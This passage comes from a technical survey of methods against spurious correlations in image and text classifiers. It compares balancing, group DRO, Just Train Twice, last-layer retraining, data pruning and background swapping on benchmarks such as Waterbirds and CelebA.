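| Waterbird on land | 56 | 85.6 |
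| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 4.5 |

In each row, the number of images times the weight is 4,795, so every group has the same total weight and the background-only rule again scores 50%. Researchers often get the same effect by picking a group at random and then a random image from that group. Each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

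Balancing only the labels would leave the correlation between bird type and background in place. Suppose someone without group labels randomly cut the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds. About 1,057 of the remaining landbirds would be on land and 56 on water, and the background would still match the bird type in 95% of the images.

### Hair colour in CelebA

The other standard test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated traits. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the annotators recorded as male or female. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for the training set:

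| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CelebA in the standard way, it reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on the worst group. Blond men, who make up less than 1% of the data, are typically the worst group.

The spurious correlation in CelebA works differently from the one in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for both. But gender can still affect the best guess when hair color is unclear. If hair could be either dark blond or light brown, "not blond" is much more likely to be correct for a man than for a woman.

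Subsampling CelebA leaves 1,387 images per group, which together make up 3.4% of the total. But it balances only the attribute that someone chose to label. Hair colour in CelebA also correlates with age and having a beard (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, *Out of Spuriousity*, 2024), so other shortcuts may remain.

### Why reweighting can stop working

Reweighting and subsampling both give the groups equal influence, but they produce different classifiers in large networks, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. With reweighting, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. Wider networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. With subsampling, extra width reduced the worst-group error,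 to 15.1% in one wide network. That network's average error was 11.1%, about the same as the narrow reweighted network's 11.3%.

Part of the explanation is that once a network classifies every training image correctly and with confidence, every loss is so close to zero that multiplying it by 85.6 still leaves it close to zero.

If a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly and nothing penalises large parameters, logistic regression, a linear classifier, converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't move them, so it has no effect on where this boundary lies. Discarding examples can move the boundary by changing which ones are nearest.

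This explains why reweighting has no effect, but not why the classifier comes to rely on the spurious cue. Sagawa and colleagues propose that this happens because training favours solutions that memorise as few images as possible. Memorising an image here means fitting it through peculiarities that don't help with any other image.

Suppose that a rule based on the bird gets 10% of the training images wrong because some birds are small or partly hidden. A network that uses this rule has to memorise about 480 Waterbirds images to fit the whole training set, while a network that uses the background has to memorise only the 240 minority images. After subsampling, the bird rule leaves about 22 images to memorise, far fewer than the 112 left by the background rule.

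They proved a version of this for a linear classifier that can use random noise in the data to memorise examples. The theorem requires the majority groups to make up at least 99.95% of the data, so it doesn't cover Waterbirds, where they make up 95%. But in simulations the effect also appeared when the majority groups made up 90% and the core feature was very noisy, and it disappeared when the groups were equal in size.

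*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers another reason, based on outliers. A max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more extreme ones than a small group. This matters most when the data have heavy tails, so that values far from the average are fairly common. A large group can then push the boundary towards a small one. The paper proves that, under these conditions, discarding data until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst-group error.

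Reweighting can still work if something stops the network from fitting every image, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or an early end to training. Idrissi and colleagues found that without such restraints, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling. They also noticed that stopping a reweighted network early is in effect a form of subsampling. They estimated that their best reweighted network for CelebA had trained on only 44% of the majority images when it stopped.

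### Group distributionally robust optimization

The usual yardstick for balancing is the worst-group training mentioned earlier, which is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. As a formula:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues adjust the emphasis gradually:

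1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw an image and compute its loss.
3. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Reweighting sets each group's weight before training, based on the group's size. Group DRO raises a group's weight during training when the network does badly on it, whatever its size.

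But group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. With ordinary settings, the network fitted every training image, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. Stopping training early raised it to 88.3% on CelebA and from 76.9% to 86.0% on Waterbirds.

They also found that accuracy drops more from training to test images in small groups. To compensate, they added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In networks with a strong penalty on large parameters, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

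### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to do without them by using a network's mistakes to find the minority images:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each image from the error set appears several times and every other image once.
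4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way.

The method relies on the order of learning described earlier, since a network that has so far learned mostly the background will misclassify birds on the wrong background. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

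About half of the images in the error set were waterbirds on water, a majority group (roughly 136 of 257, based on the proportions that Liu and colleagues report). When the researchers removed these images from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so repeating them also helps to correct the imbalance between the labels.

The specific images in the error set hardly mattered. When the researchers swapped each image for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by roughly balancing the groups. For example, if every image in the error set appeared 20 times, the background would match the bird in about 74% of the new training set, down from 95%.

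Training of the first network has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and accuracy was lower with fewer or more. Le and colleagues note that a network with nearly perfect training accuracy makes too few mistakes to learn from. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) write in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that the approach also struggles when the spurious cue is weak or rare.

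### How simple balancing compares

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the specialised methods are worth the trouble. They compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and ran each combination five times. They then kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is a separate set of images for comparing candidate models. The worst-group accuracies on the test sets were:

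| Method | Group labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Subsampling by label | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting by label | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
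| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between group DRO and the two forms of group balancing were within the noise. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

Group DRO's higher average comes from one text dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%. The task there is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious cue is a negation word such as "never", which most of the sentences don't contain. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding data to remove such a mild correlation does more harm than good.

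The 85.5% for standard training on Waterbirds is much higher than the 60.0% Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Idrissi and colleagues searched many settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Compared with that stronger baseline, subsampling by group added only 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.9 on CelebA.

### Retraining only the last layer

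An image classifier such as ResNet50 has two parts. Most of its layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balance the data for the last layer alone:

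1. Train the whole network on the full, unbalanced training set in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of images with group labels and subsample it so that the groups are equal. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set.
4. Train a new last layer on the features of these images, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
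5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random subsets and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Because the earlier layers were frozen, they must already have contained enough information about the bird or the hair to reach these accuracies.

To check this more directly, the researchers trained networks on different versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

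| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without mismatched backgrounds did badly on ordinary test images, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds. It had therefore learned the core feature but underused it, because its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Low worst-group accuracy is thus weak evidence that a network failed to learn the object.

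These networks had an advantage because the researchers had pretrained them on ImageNet, which contains many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. In one set, the easy cue was a digit on top and the core feature was a piece of clothing below. A network trained on perfectly correlated pairs got 0% on its worst group, but a new last layer trained on balanced data recovered the clothing with high accuracy. Cars and trucks were harder to recover when the correlation was perfect, but a new last layer could recover them too when 1% of the training images broke the correlation. Extreme simplicity bias therefore seems to require both a perfectly correlated shortcut and a core feature that is much harder to learn.

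### Choosing the final model

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them afterwards to choose among versions of the network trained with different settings. The version with the best average accuracy may rely heavily on the shortcut.

When Liu and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found that the same change lowered worst-group accuracy for every method they compared. Subsampling by group lost the least, at 10.4 points on average, and standard training lost 15.6.

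Liu and colleagues reply that a few labels are enough. With 119 labelled images, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, but it reached only 76.0% with half as many. For CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labelling a hundred images takes little work, but someone must first know which attribute to label. Kirichenko and colleagues add that a developer who has such labels should train on them, as last-layer retraining does, instead of using them only to choose between models.

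In a recent comparison on Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer selected models by ordinary validation accuracy and measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for standard training, 82.2% for group DRO and 90.7% for last-layer retraining. Group DRO had reached 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues tuned it for the worst group, so much of its advantage may depend on that tuning. Last-layer retraining scored only about two points lower than in its original paper, but it still needs group labels to assemble its balanced set. All these methods also fail badly without any minority images.

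### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

Methods that do well on Waterbirds often don't do well on other tests of the same problem. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

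Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- Benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly.

For the third requirement, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network in the standard way and another with reweighting, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

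K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | standard network) ]

Discouraging the shortcut helps a lot when K is well above zero. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. This means something other than the spurious correlation makes NICO++ hard, and a poor score on it is weak evidence of how well a method deals with shortcuts. The disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against Waterbirds than it first appears.

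Waterbirds did well on the third requirement, and CelebA did fairly well. ImageNetBG, another test of reliance on backgrounds, failed all three. A standard network's accuracy barely differed between the ImageNetBG groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. MultiNLI failed the third requirement. Bell and colleagues say this is no criticism of the dataset, since its makers designed it for another purpose. But the failure weakens the case for group DRO, because MultiNLI was the only dataset where that method clearly beat simple balancing.

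It is somewhat circular to measure a benchmark's difficulty with reweighting and then use that benchmark to judge reweighting. But Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they used group DRO to compute K. The measure also requires group labels, so it can't assess a benchmark whose spurious attributes nobody has recorded.

They advise developers with a new dataset to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. In their test, this gave the best or equal best result on five of eight datasets, but the gains were mostly under one point. On another dataset, it led to a method that scored 72.3%, when simple resampling would have scored 80.0%. This is weak evidence for the advice. Their finding that reweighting, resampling and group DRO score consistently well across benchmarks is probably more useful.

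Idrissi and colleagues argue that if a network can get the best score in their comparison on Waterbirds from 224 images, either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571. Success on such a task may not carry over to practical problems. Bell and colleagues give the example of Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Vision models do worse on pictures from non-Western regions, but K is low, so methods that target spurious correlations may do little to close the gap.

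CelebA's gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators. Bell and colleagues think that building a standard task on these labels reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, so they also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, however well it works as a test.

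## Removing a few training images

Balancing Waterbirds by subsampling discards 95% of the images, and many of those may be harmless. If a network learns the shortcut mainly from certain images in the majority groups, removing only those might be enough. Mulchandani and Kim looked for such images and concluded that they are the ones in which the object is hard to recognise.

### A line on 100 photographs

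They score an image's difficulty by the network's error on it early in training:

difficulty(x) = ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels, y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. If there are two labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the error is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. If that probability is 0.2, the error is 1.13, and the maximum is 1.41. The researchers computed the score after one to ten epochs, depending on the dataset. By the end of training, a large network has usually fitted every image, so the errors would differ much less.

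Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the original photographs to score them. Then they drew a vertical line down the middle of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line on every image of a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training.

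The network misclassified nearly all of the test images when the line was on the 100 hardest training images, and almost none when it was on the 100 easiest, even with a thicker line. The network learned the line from the easy images in the first few epochs but later stopped relying on it. With the hard images, its reliance on the line stayed the same or grew. For sets of 100 images between these extremes, misclassifications increased with the difficulty of the images, and the increase was steeper for harder sets.

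A likely explanation is that the line can lower the loss only on images where some loss remains after the network uses the core feature. Once a network recognises an ordinary aeroplane by its shape, the line barely lowers the loss, but on a blurred or oddly cropped aeroplane, the line may be the easiest way to get the label right.

Easy examples can still do harm. Mulchandani and Kim ran a similar test on the MultiNLI sentences, adding the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when they added it to the easiest examples, and 1.0% when they added it to the hardest.

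### Eyeglasses and dog sleds

The next step was to remove images instead of adding a cue. The task, built from CelebA, was to tell men from women. Some of the men in the training set wore eyeglasses, and none of the women did. A network trained on images without eyeglasses classified women with glasses well at test time, but accuracy on these women fell sharply when the training set included some men with glasses.

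The researchers then removed the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, and accuracy on women with glasses rose sharply. Removing as many as 97% of the men with glasses, starting from the easiest, did not help. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers say the removed tenth was 1% of the training set, but the counts in their appendix (2,500 men with glasses among 10,000 people) imply 2.5%.

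That version requires someone to know which men wear glasses. But images of men with glasses were spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so the hardest images in the dataset include the hardest images of men with glasses. Mulchandani and Kim therefore dropped the hardest images of each class without using any information about glasses, and accuracy on women with glasses again improved. However, this method also discards hard images unrelated to the shortcut.

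They found the same on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes whose objects usually appear with strong contextual cues. Photographs of skis and of dog sleds both tend to show snow, trees, hills and people. The researchers kept 100 ski images and 59 dog-sled images, choosing the sled images with the least of this scenery, so that snow was correlated with the ski label. Pruning the hardest images of each class reduced the share of dog sleds that the network labelled as skis. Pruning 4% to 20% of each class removes only 4 to 20 ski images, so the result could depend a good deal on which images were removed.

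### Why the same step fails with a strong cue

The score measures how hard the whole image is, including the cue. In the eyeglasses task the cue is weak because many men don't wear glasses, so the network still has to learn faces, and a man's score depends mostly on his face. In Waterbirds the cue is strong, and the network learns it first. A barely visible gull on the sea gets a low score because the sea predicts the correct label, while a clearly visible sparrow on the sea gets a high score. The hardest images are therefore mostly those that break the correlation, which are the worst ones to remove.

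Fazla and Hashemi measured how much damage this does. They ranked the Waterbirds images by the same kind of early-error score, kept only some of them, and trained a network in the standard way (with the two classes weighted equally):

| Images kept | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Easiest 80% | 28.6% | 94.8% |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9% | 93.9% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 96.7% |
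| Hardest 10% | 88.1% | 89.5% |

Dropping the hardest fifth of the training images, much as one would for a weak cue, lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points. It also lowered worst-group accuracy on the three other image datasets tested. Keeping only the hardest images can also hurt. On UrbanCars, where the background is the cue for whether a car is an urban or a country model, training on only the hardest 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 66.0% for the full dataset. Some images are hard because they are unusual or unclear, and a network trained mostly on such images learns badly.

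For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to remove the hardest images from the majority groups only. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%.

It is unclear how much of that gain comes from removing hard images in particular, because they also pruned until the two classes were the same size. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so this step alone removes more than half of the dataset, and all the removed images are landbirds on land. The 184 landbirds on water then make up at least 17% of the landbirds instead of 5%, which brings the groups considerably closer to balance. Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% by subsampling the groups at random, although in a separate experiment with its own tuning.

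### Telling a weak cue from a strong one

Someone with a new dataset has to know which situation applies before removing anything. Mulchandani and Kim sorted the examples by difficulty, divided them into quarters and counted how many in each quarter had the cue. In the eyeglasses task, the counts were about equal. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter held almost half of the examples with negation words, and the hardest quarter held 15%.

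A developer who suspects a particular cue can do this with a small sample. Suppose all 240 minority images in Waterbirds fell into the hardest quarter, which has about 1,200 images. They would make up 20% of that quarter, so a person looking through 50 random images from it would expect to find about ten birds on the wrong background. The same person would find none in a sample from the easiest quarter.

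Pruning by difficulty is attractive mainly because nobody has to suspect a cue, but Mulchandani and Kim do not offer a test for unknown cues. Looking at the hardest images may still reveal a pattern, unless the cue is something a person can't see, such as a scanner's noise. The developer can also prune the hardest images as a trial, retrain, and look at the held-out images that the new network gets wrong and the original got right. If many of them show ordinary objects in unusual surroundings, the pruning has probably removed the exceptions to the spurious correlation. Average accuracy is a poor warning sign, since it fell by only three points in the disastrous case above.

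If a dataset contains both a weak cue and a strong one, pruning the hardest images might reduce reliance on the weak cue and increase reliance on the strong one.

### Scoring the bird and the background separately

Fazla and Hashemi avoid the choice by giving each image two difficulty scores, one for the spurious cue and one for the core feature. They do this without group labels:

1. Train a first model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give every image a new weight of exp(−loss / median loss). An image with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, and an image with three times the median loss gets 0.05. The model therefore concentrates on what is easy, which is mostly the background.
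2. Freeze this model and train a second one. Before computing the loss, add the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's scores.
3. Record each image's average loss over training under each model. These are its spurious score and its core score.
4. Use the first model's losses to divide the images into two clusters. Keep the cluster with high losses, which should contain the images that break the correlation, up to the number of images wanted.
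5. Fill the remaining places from the other cluster. When keeping 40% of the dataset or more, take the images with the lowest core scores. When keeping less, sample evenly across the range of core scores, because a small set of only easy images would lack variety.
6. Train an ordinary network on the selection.

The second step pushes the second model to rely on the bird. Suppose the first model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 based on a land background. If the bird is a landbird, the combined loss is only about 0.05 before the second model has learned anything, so the second model has little to learn from that image. If the bird is a waterbird, the loss is about 3.0, and the second model can reduce it only by using evidence from outside the background.

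The scores seem to separate the two features. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest core scores, the scores closely matched those from a network trained on the birds alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 (1 would mean the two sets of scores were proportional).

Standard training on 10% of Waterbirds, or about 480 images, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.2% on the full dataset, a gain of 10.8 points (11.3 in the paper's introduction). Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars and from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. Networks with other architectures also improved when trained on the images selected with a ResNet.

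Most of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing. If the fourth step worked perfectly, the 240 minority images would fill half of the 480 places. A 10% subset that used group labels to include every minority image, and filled the remaining places with random majority images, scored 92.7%. When Fazla and Hashemi gave their own method the true groups and used the core score only to choose among the majority images, it scored 92.1%, so the core score added nothing there. It did help on a set of coloured digits, where the same comparison gave 88.3% with the core score and 71.7% with random choice.

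On Waterbirds, at least, removing a few images was not enough, although Mulchandani and Kim claim that a few hard images do most of the harm. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with 20% of the images, 88.6% with 40% and 83.7% with 80%. The 80% selection drops the majority images with the hardest core features, yet its accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than the full dataset's, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The developer also has to choose how much to keep, which would be hard to do well without some group labels.

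### Removing the images that hurt a group

A training image's difficulty is an indirect guide to the harm it does. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimate that harm directly, by predicting how a network's performance on each group would change without that image.

Retraining once for every missing image would take far too long, so they use a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts a network's output from the list of images it trained on:

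predicted output on test image z = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over every training image i in the list

The output is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The coefficient τ(z)ᵢ is the estimated contribution of training image i. If it is negative, the network should do better on z without that image. Jain and colleagues estimate the coefficients with a technique called TRAK, which compares how each training image and each test image would push the network's parameters. They average over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. They then proceed as follows:

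1. Average the coefficients over the validation images in each group, which gives every training image one number per group.
2. Combine these numbers into a single score, weighting each group by exp(its average loss) so that groups with poor results count more.
3. Remove every training image with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose two groups have average losses of 1.5 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.79 and 0.21. A training image that contributes −0.02 to the first group and +0.03 to the second gets a score of 0.79 × (−0.02) + 0.21 × 0.03 ≈ −0.009. Because the score is negative, the image is removed, even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

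The method needs group labels only for the validation set. Jain and colleagues also built a version that needs none. It looks for the validation images whose coefficients differ most from the rest, on the theory that a group with its own failures depends on different training images, and treats those as the group to protect. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Group labels | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds |
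|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Datamodels, without labels | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Datamodels | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Subsampling by group | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
| Reweighting by group | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% |

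The advantage over subsampling is clearest in the age task, in which a network classifies faces as young or old. Young women and old men make up about 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Subsampling to balance the groups removes 30,000 images. Removing about 10,000 images chosen using datamodels, still a fifth of the dataset, gave a better result.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the spurious correlation. The kinds of image with the most negative scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these labels were wrong. For example, some of the grey hair was platinum blond. Removing five such categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. This is a useful by-product, but it means the scores pick out harmful images of any kind, including mislabelled ones.

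Jain and colleagues also tried the version without labels on ImageNet, where nobody had marked the groups in advance. For the tench, a freshwater fish, it separated pictures with a person from those without, and for cauliflowers it separated cooked from uncooked. Pruning then improved worst-group accuracy on the four classes they targeted, with little effect on ImageNet as a whole. Each class had only 50 test images, so the size of these gains is uncertain. They note that no method can protect every possible group without labels, because someone could always define a group that consists of the classifier's mistakes.

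### When people prune to save computing time

Most people who prune datasets do it to reduce the computation needed for training. They look for a coreset, a small subset that trains a network about as well as the full dataset, and usually judge it by average accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how coreset selection affects spurious correlations, using five difficulty scores and several selection methods on ten image and text datasets.

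They measure the strength of the correlation in a subset by its bias level:

bias level = max over labels y and attributes a of P(a | y) / P(a)

In Waterbirds, 95.0% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 25.9% of all birds, so the bias level is 0.950 / 0.259 ≈ 3.7. It is 1 in a dataset with equal groups.

The risk depends on how the images are scored. Scores computed by training a network on the dataset, including the one Mulchandani and Kim use, tend to identify the images that break the correlation. Anyone who uses them to keep easy or typical images may therefore discard the minority groups without noticing. Scores that measure how far an image lies from similar images in a pretrained network's features are much worse at identifying these exceptions. On a version of UrbanCars where the cue is an object beside the car, one such score found them with an average precision of 5.2%, barely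 better than the 5.0% expected by chance. Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that these scores are less likely to worsen the bias by accident, but are no use for finding the minority images.

When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected difficult images, a lower bias level did not reliably lead to better worst-group accuracy either. The hardest 10% of UrbanCars in Fazla and Hashemi's experiments may be an example. A network trained on a very small coreset of highly typical images can reach a high average accuracy while doing badly on the minority groups.

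Pruning can also upset the balance between classes, or even remove a class completely. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) addresses this by keeping more images from the classes that a network performs poorly on. DRoP can protect groups as well as classes, but only with group labels. Fazla and Hashemi cite this paper and work by Dharmasiri and colleagues as evidence that ordinary pruning scores do not consistently give good worst-group accuracy.

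### Deleting images after training

All the methods above remove images and then train a new network. Adjusting the existing network would take less compute, but may leave the shortcut in place, even when only a few images caused it.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images of one class. They measured how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, one to three examples among at least 50,000 training images were enough for a clear effect. Small patterns in a corner usually needed more examples, and some types of network barely learned them. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

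Differences in method may explain why Mulchandani and Kim, in contrast, found that a line on 100 easy images did almost no harm. Yang and colleagues chose their images at random, used a much more conspicuous pattern, and counted a shift in probability even when the predicted label stayed the same. They also found the effect with natural cues in NICO++, where they made a setting such as autumn appear in training with only one kind of object. Ten such pictures significantly increased mistakes in five of nine trials.

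They then tried to remove the effect of the noise pattern from trained networks by continuing training without the altered images for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. Separately, they estimated mathematically how the parameters would have differed without those images and adjusted them to match. Both methods left the correlation about as strong as before, whether the network had seen 3 altered images or 100. Continued training probably failed because none of the remaining images contained the pattern, so nothing in the data pushed the network to stop responding to it.

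Yang and colleagues tested deletion with only one pattern and two fairly simple methods, so a better method might succeed. Strongly penalizing large parameters, or adding random noise to the inputs during training, weakened the correlation but did not eliminate it.

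## Swapping the background behind the object

Balancing and pruning can only use the images a dataset already has. If every waterbird in it is on water, no subset will include one on land. Cutting the birds out of their backgrounds and pasting them onto land creates the missing combination. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) used this technique to measure how much ordinary classifiers rely on backgrounds, and then trained classifiers on the pasted images.

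### How much classifiers rely on the background

They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle. The result, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then made altered versions of it and tested two ResNet50 networks, one trained on the original photographs and one on objects pasted onto random backgrounds:

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
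|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Background only, with the object tiled over | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random guessing would score 11.1%, so the first network got a good deal of information from the background alone. The drop from 73.8% to 53.6% is the better measure of this reliance, because both sets of images have the same pasting defects, such as rough edges. The earlier drop from 86.0% to 73.8% does not measure it, because the new background still suits the class. Pasting defects probably explain much of that drop.

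Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. Training on more photographs of the same kind barely narrowed the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds. Training on random backgrounds closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by almost 13 points.

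Newer models still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They ranked each pairing by how differently classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. On average, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. On some backgrounds, more often scenes with buildings or other human surroundings, accuracy rose as the pairings became less similar.

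One vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong final answer even when many patches of the image pointed to the right object. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds, where networks underused what they had learned about the birds.

### Keeping the object and removing it

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two new images from each training image. One keeps the object and replaces the background, and its label stays the same. The other keeps the background, removes the object and fills the hole, so the original label no longer applies. They trained on all three images with the loss

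L = −log p(y | original) − log p(y | object, new background) − log(1 − p(y | background without object))

where p(y | ·) is the probability that the network gives to the original label y. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 when only the lake is left. The last term is then 3.0, and it falls to 0.69 if the network lowers that probability to 0.5. Strictly speaking, this term changes the learning algorithm as well as the data.

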